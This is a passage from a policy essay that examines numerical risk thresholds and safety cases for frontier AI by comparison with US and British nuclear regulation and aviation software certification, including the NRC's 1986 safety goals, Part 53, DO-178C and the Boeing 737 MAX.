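Even a realistic test needs a careful rule for what counts as passing. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* would require stronger safeguards once a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. A model meets this threshold when the lower end of the confidence interval for its success rate is above zero. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, which gives an interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.56. The rule is meant to keep one chance result from triggering the safeguards, but with the type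 of interval the paper uses, a single success always puts the lower end above zero, so one chance result can still trigger them.

A cautious regulator would look at the upper end of the range too. A model that fails all ten attempts may still have a true success rate as high as 31 percent, and the upper end falls below 5 percent only after about 72 failures in a row. The regulator must also set the amount of computation for each attempt, because a model that fails with little computation may succeed with more.

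A capability threshold can also contain an unstated judgement about probability. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which nobody can apply without some view of how likely the harm is. Anthropic's thresholds have also been mostly verbal, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the company a score of 25 percent for defining them in numbers. Thresholds that relied more on numbers would be easier to check, though *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cautions that thresholds necessarily centre on what people can measure, even where that leaves out part of the risk.

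The recommendation remains the best available compromise, because risk estimates are still harder to check than test results. But a regulator should require companies to publish the risk estimate behind each capability threshold and to revisit it regularly. If the number of attackers doubles, a threshold may no longer keep the risk acceptable, even though the model's scores have not changed.

### Safety cases and the probability inside them

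Once a model has crossed a capability threshold, the developer may have to write a safety case, whose conclusion can be entirely in words. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines one that concludes "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Two narrower claims support this conclusion. The first is that the system would not help attackers carry out known kinds of attack, and the second is that it creates no risk of new kinds. The developer supports these with still narrower claims until each one rests on evidence.

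A reader can then ask how confident the developer is in its claim. Barrett and colleagues compare the developer to a weather forecaster who says that tomorrow will be sunny, and whose forecasts of sun are right 19 times in 20. The 95 percent describes how far to trust the forecast, which is separate from the weather it predicts. A developer can likewise make a strong claim, such as "no cyber risk", with low confidence, or claim only that the probability of a given loss is below some figure, with higher confidence.

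High confidence is difficult to reach. Barrett and colleagues studied one small part of the case, the claim that the developer could detect a new kind of attack and take the AI offline within seven days. Seven separate pieces of the argument had to hold. For 95 percent confidence in the whole, assuming the pieces are independent, the developer needs confidence in each of

0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.993

or 99.3 percent. With more modest figures, chosen for illustration, confidence in the whole fell to about 20 percent. The calculation also punishes thoroughness, because every extra claim lowers the total, and a developer could raise its score by leaving steps out. Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers can reach the confidence that catastrophic risks would demand, but they found that trying to calculate it can improve the case.

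Even 95 percent confidence may leave a large risk. Suppose a company is 95 percent confident that the yearly risk of a disaster is one in a million, and that if its argument is wrong the risk is one in 100. The overall risk is

(0.95 × 1/1,000,000) + (0.05 × 1/100) ≈ 1 in 2,000

which is about 500 times the figure in the claim. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Putting the conclusion in words does not remove this problem. "Unacceptable" still implies some level of risk, and the regulator still has to ask what would happen if the argument failed.

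Jackson and colleagues would include the results of risk models in the evidence for a safety case, which would at least make these probabilities explicit. This is hardest for unfamiliar dangers. If the developer doubts that its monitoring would catch a new kind of attack in time, it has to assess the remaining risk, but it cannot easily do so for an attack nobody has imagined. Ziosi and colleagues warn that safety cases may create a false sense of safety for this reason.

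Barrett and colleagues recommend bringing in outsiders to look for flaws in the argument. They report that external reviewers of one missile defence system found that it might launch by accident. A regulator could require such a review and make the company publish every objection it had not answered. Officials would learn more about what to fix from those objections than from an overall confidence of 95 percent.

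## Nuclear power: numerical goals that guide but do not decide

American regulators have calculated the risk of reactor accidents since the 1970s without ever fully trusting the results. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes numerical goals for the chance that a reactor accident will kill someone, but it licenses plants mainly by checking them against engineering rules, and it sets no numerical goal for sabotage.

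### Licensing without probabilities

US law requires reactors to provide "adequate protection" to public health and safety, a phrase that Congress left the regulator to interpret. In the early years nobody could calculate the chance of an accident, so the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, asked whether a plant could withstand specified accidents. Typically, the designer had to show that if the largest cooling pipe snapped, outside electricity failed and one piece of safety equipment did not work, the remaining equipment would stop the fuel from overheating.

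Real accidents might differ from the specified ones, so the commission relied on pessimistic assumptions and defence in depth. Metal tubes hold the fuel, a steel vessel surrounds the tubes, and a containment building surrounds the vessel. The commission also preferred sites away from large towns.

This approach still depended on a judgement of probability. In 1971 the commission sorted accidents into nine classes. The ninth contained accidents worse than any the plant had to withstand, such as a partly melted core and a ruptured containment building. Environmental reviews of individual plants ignored this class because the commission considered such accidents too unlikely to matter, although it had no calculation to support that judgement. Becker (1989), writing for a federal appeals court in *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC*, recounts that courts accepted this practice.

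Some engineers already wanted numerical safety targets. In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority suggested setting an acceptable frequency for each size of accident, measured by the amount of radioactive iodine that escaped. According to the NRC, the American regulator's staff proposed in 1973 that serious accidents should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. Nobody yet had a method for showing whether a plant met such a target.

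### The Reactor Safety Study and the Lewis review

The Reactor Safety Study, which the NRC published in 1975, supplied one. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the work. The analysts started with an event that could begin an accident and followed what would happen if each safety system worked or failed. They then multiplied the probabilities along each path. With invented figures, one path might look like this:

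- A large pipe breaks: 1 in 1,000 per year
- Emergency cooling then fails: 1 in 100
- The containment building then fails: 1 in 10

1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1 in 1,000,000 per year

The analysts estimated the chance that emergency cooling would fail by working backwards through the pumps, valves, power supplies and human errors that could disable it. They had failure records for many of these parts. Engineers call this method probabilistic risk assessment.

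The study estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. Its summary was more reassuring about deaths, giving a one-in-a-million chance per year that an accident at one of 100 reactors would kill at least 1,000 people, about the same as the chance that a meteorite would kill that many.

Critics attacked these figures, and the NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review them. The group reported in 1978 that it could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. It criticised the study's data, statistics and treatment of failures with a shared cause. It also found the study hard to follow and its summary misleading.

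Shared causes can make backup systems much more likely to fail together. Suppose a plant has two emergency pumps, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing to start. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail 1 time in 10,000. But if one failure in 20 comes from something that disables both, such as the same maintenance mistake, both fail about 1 time in 1,700. An analyst who assumed independence would underestimate the chance of losing both pumps by a factor of about six, even with the right figure for each pump.

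The Lewis group nevertheless thought the method sound and urged the NRC to use it more, particularly to decide which safety problems deserved attention. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable.

Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The study had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that the licensing rules focused on. This ranking of dangers had been more useful than the study's overall estimate of one melt in 20,000 reactor-years, which the accident neither confirmed nor refuted. Murray and colleagues likewise expect their models of AI-assisted cybercrime to be more useful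 for ranking dangers than for estimating the total risk.

### How the NRC came to set goals

After Three Mile Island, a presidential commission told the NRC to state its safety philosophy more clearly. The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety had already recommended numerical goals. The committee conceded that engineers would often have little but their judgement to rely on, and argued that numerical goals would give them a standard to measure it against.

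The committee's trial proposal of 1980 gave extra weight to large accidents by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2. An accident that killed 1,000 people at once would count as

1,000^1.2 ≈ 4,000 deaths

This partly answered Kaplan and Garrick's objection that multiplying probability by consequence treats one huge disaster like many small accidents.

Other proposals disagreed about the limit in a way that better data on pumps could not have settled, because the choice depended heavily on values. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade body, wanted an individual's annual risk of death from a plant to stay below 1 in 100,000. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute suggested an upper bound ten times higher, about 1 in 10,000, which he thought comparable to the risks people accept in ordinary life.

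The NRC published draft goals in 1982 and a revised version in 1983, which it tried out for two years. During the trial, staff found that several past decisions were generally consistent with the goals, but this finding depended on how they applied the goals and treated the uncertainties.

### The 1986 goals and their arithmetic

The final policy statement of 1986 contains two qualitative goals. The first is that individuals should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health" from nuclear plants. The second is that the risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to society's other risks.

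Two numerical objectives support these goals. The risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. The risk of fatal cancer from a plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk from all other causes of cancer. With the rounded American death rates that the NRC has used, the arithmetic is as follows:

| Type of death | People considered | Existing risk per person per year | 0.1 percent of that risk |
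|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt death in an accident | Average person within 1 mile of the plant | 5 in 10,000 (1 in 2,000) | 5 in 10 million (1 in 2 million) |
| Cancer | Population within 10 miles | 2 in 1,000 (1 in 500) | 2 in a million (1 in 500,000) |

The NRC chose 0.1 percent as low enough that people living near a plant would have no special reason for concern. It added that a higher risk would not necessarily be "significant", so the numerical goal does not fully define that term.

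The cancer objective supports a goal about society but does not limit the total number of deaths. The advisory committee pointed out in 1985 that the objective concerns individual risk, because it does not depend on how many people live nearby. Two plants that each imposed a cancer risk of 1 in 500,000 per year would both meet it, even if one had 1,000 people within 10 miles and the other had a million. The expected deaths would be 0.002 per year at the first plant and 2 per year at the second. Across the world's eight billion people, the same individual risk would mean 16,000 expected deaths a year, so a regulator of a technology with worldwide effects, such as frontier AI, could not simply copy the figure.

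### Core damage and large releases

To check a plant against the health objectives, an analyst has to estimate the weather, the speed of evacuation and the effects of radiation as well as the chance of an accident. The NRC therefore looked for simpler measures that depended only on the plant.

Its first attempt went badly. The 1986 statement suggested that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but did not say how large a release had to be. In 1990 staff proposed to count any release that could promptly kill at least one person. By 1993 they had found that the guideline would then be far stricter than the health objectives it was supposed to represent. Suppose 100 people live within a mile and a release kills one of them. The average risk to each is

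1/1,000,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 100 million per year

which is 50 times below the objective for prompt deaths. The NRC had chosen a probability before it had defined the harm. It abandoned the search for a definition in June 1993.

Two other measures proved more practical. One is the frequency of core damage, for which the NRC adopted a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Reactors worldwide have suffered core damage more often than this. The other is the frequency of a large early release, which might reach neighbours before they could evacuate. Its usual benchmark is 1 in 100,000 per year, which corresponds to the containment failing in one out of ten core-damage accidents.

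The second benchmark satisfies the objective for prompt deaths as long as such a release would kill no more than 1 in 20 of the people within a mile:

1/100,000 × 1/20 = 1 in 2 million per year

Separate targets for core damage and containment also discourage designers from relying on prevention or containment alone. A plant with a very low estimated chance of a core melt could meet a combined target with a weak containment building, leaving its neighbours with little protection if that estimate was too low.

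### What the numbers are allowed to decide

Under the 1986 statement, the goals did not replace the NRC's regulations, and meeting them was not enough to license a plant. In 1990 the commissioners reviewed risk assessments from a sample of plants, all of which did better than the health objectives, but still decided that the results were too uncertain to use as licensing standards. They wanted staff to use the goals to judge whether the regulations as a whole were strict enough, as the advisory committee had proposed.

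The numbers can still affect individual plants. When the NRC wants an existing plant to add equipment beyond what adequate protection requires, it must normally show that the change would increase safety substantially and that the benefit would justify the cost. Under guidelines from 1995, reducing core damage frequency by at least 1 in 10,000 per year is clearly substantial. For smaller reductions, staff also consider how likely the containment is to fail. The goals therefore limit the regulator as well as the industry, because the owner of a plant with a low calculated risk can more easily resist demands for improvement.

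In 1983 the NRC valued such improvements at $1,000 for each person-rem avoided. Person-rems are the sum of the radiation doses, in rem, received by everyone affected. An improvement that spared 1,000 people a dose of 1 rem each would therefore justify spending $1 million. The advisory committee worried that calculations like this would come to dominate decisions.

The NRC was not always consistent about how far to trust its risk estimates. In 1983 it refused to write risk limits into its regulations because it doubted that anyone could verify compliance. Two years later it concluded that existing plants posed "no undue risk" and needed no new design rules. Becker notes that it apparently based this conclusion on probabilistic risk assessments. Commissioner James Asselstine dissented, arguing that the assessments were too unreliable to support that confidence. An estimate too weak to show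 that a plant breaches a limit is also weak evidence that the plant needs no improvement. In the Limerick case, the court ruled on procedural grounds that the NRC could not use its general policy to avoid considering design improvements for severe accidents.

The goals also leave out much of what makes a plant safe, including how well it is run. Bad decisions by operators had contributed heavily to the accident at Three Mile Island. In 1987 the advisory committee called for a separate measure of plant operation, because the calculations dealt mainly with design. The commissioners agreed that good operation was vital, but said they could not express it in numbers as they had the other objectives.

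### The NRC's reply to its critics

Critics of the goals complained that the NRC relied too much on uncertain calculations. The commission replied in the 1986 statement that numerical methods reveal uncertainty rather than cause it. If an engineer doesn't know how melted fuel will behave, a rule that never mentions melted fuel doesn't reduce that ignorance. But an analyst who has to estimate the chance of containment failure must at least admit what is unknown.

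The reply is right about where uncertainty comes from, but it depends on the analyst reporting that uncertainty. The summary of the Reactor Safety Study had obscured much of it with comparisons to meteorites. The NRC now uses the mean, so unlikely but severe possibilities affect the result. In its policy statement, it also asks analysts to identify the most important uncertainties and to support their figures with other engineering arguments. The advisory committee observed that this still did not settle how officials should use such uncertain information in a particular decision.

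The Limerick plant, 25 miles from Philadelphia, provides better evidence for the NRC's position. Its owner carried out a detailed risk assessment that included fires and earthquakes. According to NRC staff, the assessment led directly to several changes during construction that reduced risk. The owner learned where the plant was weak even though no regulation set a maximum for the estimated risk. This supports requiring companies to estimate risk more than it supports setting a numerical limit on the estimates.

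### Sabotage: a specified attack in place of a probability

The NRC left sabotage out of its goals because there was "no basis on which to provide a measure of risk". Limerick Ecology Action, a citizens' group, challenged this omission in its case against the Limerick plant's licence. An expert from the Union of Concerned Scientists argued that at least eleven acts of sabotage by insiders between 1971 and 1981 gave analysts some basis for estimating the risk.

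Eleven acts in about a decade suggest a rate of roughly one a year across the industry, but that rate is not enough to estimate how often a saboteur would try to melt a core or how often one would succeed. The court accepted the NRC's view in 1989, mainly because the group had not offered a workable way to estimate the risk. By contrast, when opponents of restarting Three Mile Island showed that researchers could measure psychological stress in a community, an NRC licensing board ordered the agency to consider that stress.

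The NRC's case was weak on sabotage. Its staff judged that sabotage added no more risk than the uncertainty already in the accident estimates, but they could not have known this if, as they also said, no available method could analyse the risk of sabotage.

Even without a probability of attack, the NRC requires each plant to have a security plan and to defend itself against a specified attack, known as the design basis threat. The assumed attackers have military training, automatic weapons and explosives. They may operate in several teams and have help from an insider, and plants must also prepare for vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The NRC keeps the exact number of attackers and the details of their weapons secret. At least every three years, mock attackers test the guards at each plant.

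A test like this is possible because the NRC has specified the attack. Inspectors can see whether guards reach their positions in time, but nobody can observe whether the yearly chance of sabotage is one in a million. Officials still have to decide how strong the attackers should be, which requires some view of what is plausible. The NRC strengthened the specified attack after 11 September 2001. Before it had finished, a campaign group complained in *The NRC’s Dirty Little Secret* (Committee to Bridge the Gap) that the agency's security review had no timetable or specific goals. The NRC also decided not to require plants to stop a hijacked airliner, and left that job to other parts of government.

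A frontier AI regulator could similarly specify an attacker, for example a small group with graduate training in biology and $100,000, and require a company to show that its safeguards would stop that group from getting useful help. The test would not measure how many such groups exist. Such a test would also be hard to design for loss of control, because nobody knows what the AI system would try.

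### The March 2026 rule: applicants propose their own measures

The NRC's newest licensing rule gives risk assessment a larger role but still sets no numerical limit on overall risk. *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), usually called Part 53, was published on 30 March 2026 and took effect on 29 April. It is optional, and developers can still use the older licensing routes (law firm Morgan Lewis, *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors*, 2026).

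An applicant under Part 53 must propose at least one measure of the plant's total risk and a level for the plant to meet. For example, the applicant might propose that the yearly risk of death for the most exposed neighbour should stay below one in a million. The NRC then decides whether to accept the measure and the level. The NRC's *Part 53*, a summary of the rule, lists several older requirements that applicants can now avoid. One is that safety systems must keep working when any single component fails. Applicants can instead use a broader risk analysis, such as a probabilistic risk assessment or another systematic method.

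The two numerical health objectives from 1986 do not bind applicants. NRC (2026) gave three main reasons in its responses to public comments:

- **Flexibility:** Developers may have measures that suit their designs better. The health objectives remain one acceptable choice.
- **Different technology:** "Core damage" may have no clear meaning for some designs, such as molten salt reactors, whose fuel can already be liquid.
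- **No single test:** The NRC does not want any one requirement to determine whether a plant is "safe enough". A risk measure is one part of a decision that also covers matters such as defence in depth and staffing.

The point about technology explains why the NRC did not require a core damage figure, but not why it left out the health objectives, since deaths from radiation matter equally whatever the reactor's design. The NRC could also have made a health objective binding as one requirement among others, rather than as the only test. Flexibility is therefore the strongest reason for leaving the objectives out. Commenters also noted that the commissioners had already rejected including the health objectives in the rule when they approved the proposed version in 2024.

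People who wanted more numbers and people who wanted fewer both objected. One commenter asked for binding health objectives, arguing that public health should come before efficiency. The Union of Concerned Scientists warned that vague requirements would make it harder to ensure that new reactors were as safe as existing ones. By contrast, the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, wanted the risk measures moved out of the rule and into guidance. Another commenter wanted the whole section deleted, calling it a "back-door" way to reintroduce the health objectives.

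The freedom to propose a measure could burden applicants. One commenter pointed out that the NRC had taken years to agree on its own goals, so an applicant could hardly develop a new measure and get it approved during a single application. The commenter expected applicants to fall back on the 1986 figures, which would then become requirements in practice. The NRC disagreed and promised further guidance on alternatives. *Part 53*, an analysis by the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that supports nuclear power, lists the lack of a clear standard for "safe enough" among the rule's main faults.

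One commenter disliked the rule's phrase "risk performance objective" because people measure performance but calculate risk. The NRC kept the phrase, saying that an objective can rest on either measurement or calculation. The difference still affects enforcement, because an inspector can measure a leak but can only check the assumptions behind a yearly risk of one in a million.

The NRC was more receptive to the argument that knowing the exact risk matters less than knowing that it is comfortably low. It agreed that a plant with a large margin may need less detailed analysis. Several developers of very small reactors expect to show that no credible accident could give anyone off site a dose above 100 rem, which NRC researchers have used as the lower threshold for early death. If the developers are right, they would not need a precise accident frequency to meet the objective for prompt deaths.

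Under Part 53, as under the rules for frontier AI, the developer proposes the criteria for judging safety. But the NRC must approve both the criteria and the plant before the nuclear developer can build it. California's law lets an AI company choose its own thresholds and release its model without anyone's approval.

### Proposals that would give the numbers more power

In July 2026 the NRC proposed a much broader, 553-page revision of its rules, according to *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026). President Trump had ordered the agency in May 2025 to adopt "determinate and data-backed thresholds" where feasible, so that safety assessments would focus on credible risks.

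Under the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the estimated frequency of an event, such as a pipe break, would help determine how strictly a designer had to prepare for it. Designers could leave out events rare enough to count as not credible. The frequency thresholds would appear in guidance, and applicants could argue for a different approach.

The proposal would also let plant owners use core damage and large early release figures to decide whether they need permission for a change. At present an owner needs approval if a change would increase the frequency of accidents by more than a minimal amount, but since 1999 the NRC has not let owners use a risk assessment to show that the increase is minimal.

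Owners would save time on harmless changes, but an error in a risk assessment would have more serious consequences than it does today. If the owner's model overlooked a shared cause of failure, the calculation could show a minimal increase in risk, and the NRC would not review the change in advance. A figure that the commissioners in 1990 considered too uncertain for a licensing standard would help determine which changes the NRC reviews in advance.

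### Britain: numerical levels and a cap on claims for software

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses pairs of figures, a "basic safety level" and a stricter "basic safety objective". In the 2014 edition of its safety assessment principles, the level for a person outside the site is a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death from accidents, and the objective is 1 in a million. For an accident that kills 100 people or more, the figures are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million per year. ONR expects a new plant to meet at least the basic safety levels. An owner who meets the objective must still reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, but inspectors need not press for further reductions.

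The second pair of figures covers the total number of deaths, which the American goals do not. A plant near a city must therefore have a lower accident frequency than the same plant in a remote area.

ONR also limits how reliable an owner may claim a safety system to be. Inspectors do not normally accept a claim that a single computer-based system will fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good the software appears. A second copy of the software does not help, because it contains the same mistakes, and testing can support only modest claims. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 demands, engineers would need about 30,000 realistic tests without a failure, since

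0.9999^30,000 ≈ 0.05

An owner who needs greater reliability must add a different kind of protection. At Sizewell B in Suffolk, the designers backed up the computer-based shutdown system with a second system that used no software. If the first fails once in 10,000 demands, the second fails once in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both fail once in 10 million demands.

A cap of this kind could make numerical estimates for AI safer to use. A company might argue that it has four safeguards, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failing. Without strong evidence, the regulator could refuse to accept a failure probability below, say, 1 in 100 for any safeguard, and it could count safeguards that rely on the same model as one. The company would then have to add a different kind of protection instead of just claiming lower failure probabilities.

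## Aviation: failure rates for parts, development standards for software

Britain's nuclear regulator caps the reliability that an owner may claim for software, while aviation regulators don't ask for a software failure rate. Aircraft makers must estimate how often equipment breakdowns could cause an accident, and the limit for the worst accidents is one in a billion per flight hour. For software, they instead follow a development standard that gets stricter as the possible consequences of a failure get worse.

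### The worse the effect, the rarer the failure must be

An aircraft maker first lists "failure conditions", such as the loss of every airspeed display, and grades each by its effect. The table shows the scale in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). European regulators use the same terms, and rail has similar figures.

| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted likelihood | Average probability per flight hour |
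|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | Any | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | Probable | 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in a billion or less |

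Each step up in severity from minor divides the permitted probability by 100. The terms also have definitions in words. "Extremely improbable" means that nobody expects the condition to occur during the entire working life of all aircraft of that type.

The FAA treats the figures as guidelines. Data on component failures are imprecise, so an estimate of three in a billion can still be acceptable. But an estimate below one in a billion can be inadequate if experience shows that the failure does happen. Manufacturers also cannot lower a risk estimate by averaging it over a long flight. If an automatic landing system fails dangerously in 5 of every billion landings, the FAA counts that as 5 in a billion per hour, even on a ten-hour flight.

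### Where one in a billion comes from

British regulators worked out the figure in the 1960s while certifying Concorde. According to the FAA's history, they reasoned as follows:

1. Severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours.
2. Roughly 10 percent of them resulted from the design of aircraft systems, so the rate for those was about one in 10 million.
3. An aircraft would have no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, and each could have an equal share of that rate.

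1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The first number came from experience and the second was a rough estimate. The third was assumed for convenience, because adding up the probabilities of every hazard had proved impractical. If an aircraft had 1,000 catastrophic failure conditions, each at the limit, they would together cause one accident per million hours, the same rate as from all causes combined in the 1960s.

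An aircraft type can have several accidents even if each of its 100 conditions meets the limit of one in a billion per hour. Suppose that 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 60,000 hours, or 60 million hours altogether. A condition exactly at the limit then has about a 6 percent chance of ever occurring, which fits the words "extremely improbable", but 100 such conditions would cause about six accidents. Real aircraft do better if most of their conditions are well below the limit, and the FAA stresses that the figures are not goals for the accident rate.

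The FAA adopted the British figures in 1982 and has kept them because it considers the resulting safety record acceptable, so their authority comes more from decades of use than from the original calculation.

### Why no single failure may be catastrophic

Designers must assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however low the estimated probability, and the aircraft must survive the failure. If one valve's failure would cause a crash, the maker cannot defend the design by calculating that the valve fails once in 10 billion hours.

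The rule makes sense because nobody can measure such a low rate. But engineers can measure a rate of one failure in 100,000 hours, and two independent parts with that rate would both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Redundancy lets engineers reach a very low failure rate by combining parts whose higher rates they can check.

The FAA counts several failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Its first circular on the subject, *System Design Analysis* (1982), reported that the most common problem with the calculations the FAA received was multiplying the probabilities of events that were not independent. The single-failure rule has a narrow exception for failures that any experienced person would agree will not occur, but manufacturers may not use probabilities to argue for it.

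A backup that has failed without anyone noticing leaves the aircraft one failure away from disaster. In *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the FAA therefore added limits for pairs of failures in which either could stay hidden for more than one flight. Typically, the chance that the hidden failure is present should be no more than 1 in 1,000. The remaining part must then fail no more than about once in a million hours:

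1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/1,000,000,000

A main part that failed once in 1,000 hours, paired with a backup that was almost never broken, could have the same combined failure rate. The new rule forbids that design because passengers on a flight with a broken backup would face a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster every hour.

### What the calculation leaves out

Under the current FAA circular, makers must consider "external events" such as lightning and bird strikes, but the definition excludes "sabotage or other similar intentional acts". Other rules deal with attackers, for example by requiring cockpit doors that resist forced entry, and separate standards cover computer security. Applying the one-in-a-billion limit to AI-assisted terrorism extends it to a kind of danger that aviation regulators excluded.

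The FAA also does not use probabilities for some emergency equipment, such as escape slides. So many things can lead to an evacuation that it considers the probability of one impossible to determine. It requires particular design features or reliability tests instead.

The FAA also does not think anyone can usefully estimate the probability that pilots will make a mistake. An analyst has to judge whether the crew would notice a failure and could reasonably deal with it in time. If so, the analysis may assume that they will, which in effect turns a qualitative judgement into a probability of 100 percent.

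### Software levels A to E

Software mistakes, which are systematic failures, are the largest omission. The FAA acknowledged in 1982 that neither it nor the industry had found a valid way to calculate the probability of errors in specifications and design. It told manufacturers to follow DO-178, the software standard published by the industry body RTCA. The current version, DO-178C, dates from 2011.

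DO-178C has five assurance levels for software. As in the rules for medical devices, the level depends only on the severity of the worst effect an error could have.

| Level | Worst effect of an error | Objectives to meet | How thoroughly tests must exercise the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Each condition in a decision must change the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision must go both ways |
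| C | Major | 62 | Every statement must run |
| D | Minor | 26 | No requirement |
| E | None | 0 | No requirement |

Typical objectives are that every requirement has a test and that every piece of code serves a requirement. At higher levels, someone other than the author must do more of the checking. Level A adds two objectives to level B. One requires engineers to check any instructions that the compiler inserts when it translates the program into machine code and that correspond to nothing the programmer wrote.

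The other is the stricter testing shown in the table. Suppose a program should raise the spoilers, the panels that help an aircraft stay on the runway, only if the left wheel and the right wheel are both on the ground. Engineers could satisfy level B with two tests, one with both wheels down and one with neither. Both tests would pass even if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and". Level A also requires a test with only one wheel down, which would reveal the mistake.

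These checks are good at finding code that departs from its requirements. They are much less help when the requirements themselves are wrong.

### The weak link between process and failure rate

Nobody has shown that software developed to level A fails less often than once in a billion hours, and DO-178 warns against converting a level into a failure rate. To establish a link between level and failure rate, researchers would have to build software for the same function to different levels and compare the failures over an enormous number of flights.

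The FAA intends its numerical limits only for "statistically controllable" hazards. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a paper on AI regulation, overlooks this. It presents the one-in-a-billion limit as a requirement for software under the DO-178 approach, and concludes that numerical thresholds are possible for highly complex systems. Aviation is a precedent for using numerical limits where engineers can measure failure rates and qualitative requirements where they cannot.

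The paper's better evidence is that no recorded crash of a commercial aircraft has been attributed to a failure in software certified under the standard. That record is impressive, but it also reflects the work of pilots and backup systems. In October 2008, bad sensor data led the flight-control computers of a Qantas Airbus A330 to push its nose down twice, injuring more than 100 people. The pilots regained control and landed. Australian investigators traced the accident to a flaw in how the software handled the data. In 28 million flight hours, the flaw had caused such dives only on this flight, so ordinary testing would have been very unlikely to reveal it.

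### How much testing can show

A system that fails at a constant rate λ has a chance of e^(−λT) of running for *T* hours without failing, which is 5 percent when λ*T* is about 3. After *T* hours without a failure, an engineer can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is below

3/*T*

To support a claim of one failure in a billion hours, an engineer needs 3 billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 340,000 years. Even with 1,000 test aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year, the testing would take 1,000 years. The tests would have to resemble real use, and any change to the software would in principle require starting them again.

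Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA set out this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also rejected two shortcuts. The first is to project how reliability will improve as programmers fix errors, but confirming such a low rate this way still takes a vast amount of testing. The second is to have several teams write the program separately and multiply the versions' failure probabilities. The multiplication is valid only if the versions fail independently, and showing that they do takes just as much testing. In an earlier experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately and found that different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict.

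Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) by asking how far tests should change a person's beliefs. For someone who starts with almost no opinion about the failure rate, *T* hours without failure give a probability of

*T* / (*T* + *t*)

that the next *t* hours will also pass without one. After 1,000 good hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50 percent, and the chance of another billion is one in a million. To end up confident of the billion, the person must have been nearly confident before the tests began. Littlewood and Strigini considered whether good development practice, mathematical proof or experience with similar systems could justify that initial confidence, and thought that none of them was strong enough.

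These results concern what engineers can demonstrate about a program, which may be as reliable as its makers hope. Testing can support modest claims. With 100 test rigs, engineers could support a failure rate of one in 10,000 hours in less than two weeks. A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, provided that the specification is right. Years of service also provide evidence, but even 300 million hours without a failure would support a rate no lower than one in 100 million hours.

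The same limit applies to a widely used AI model. If a model has answered a billion requests without contributing to a disaster, the 95 percent upper bound on its disaster rate is three per billion requests. At a billion requests a day, that could mean up to three disasters a day. Even this bound assumes that future requests will resemble past ones, but attackers will look for requests that don't.

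### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after Boeing graded a hazard too low. The aircraft's MCAS software pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. Boeing classified an unintended activation as major in normal flight and hazardous in some extreme manoeuvres. Because neither grade was catastrophic, the single-failure rule did not apply, and Boeing let MCAS act on one sensor's reading. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, and 346 people died in the crashes.

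The classification depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and counteract it within about four seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this by simulating the unwanted nose-down movement, but not the sensor failure that would cause it. In the accidents, the failed sensor also set off a stall warning and contradictory airspeed and altitude alerts, so the crews had several apparent problems to diagnose at once.

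Boeing had evidence that its assumption might be wrong. According to a US House committee's 2020 report, a Boeing test pilot in 2012 took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing later let MCAS move the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6, but did not raise the classification.

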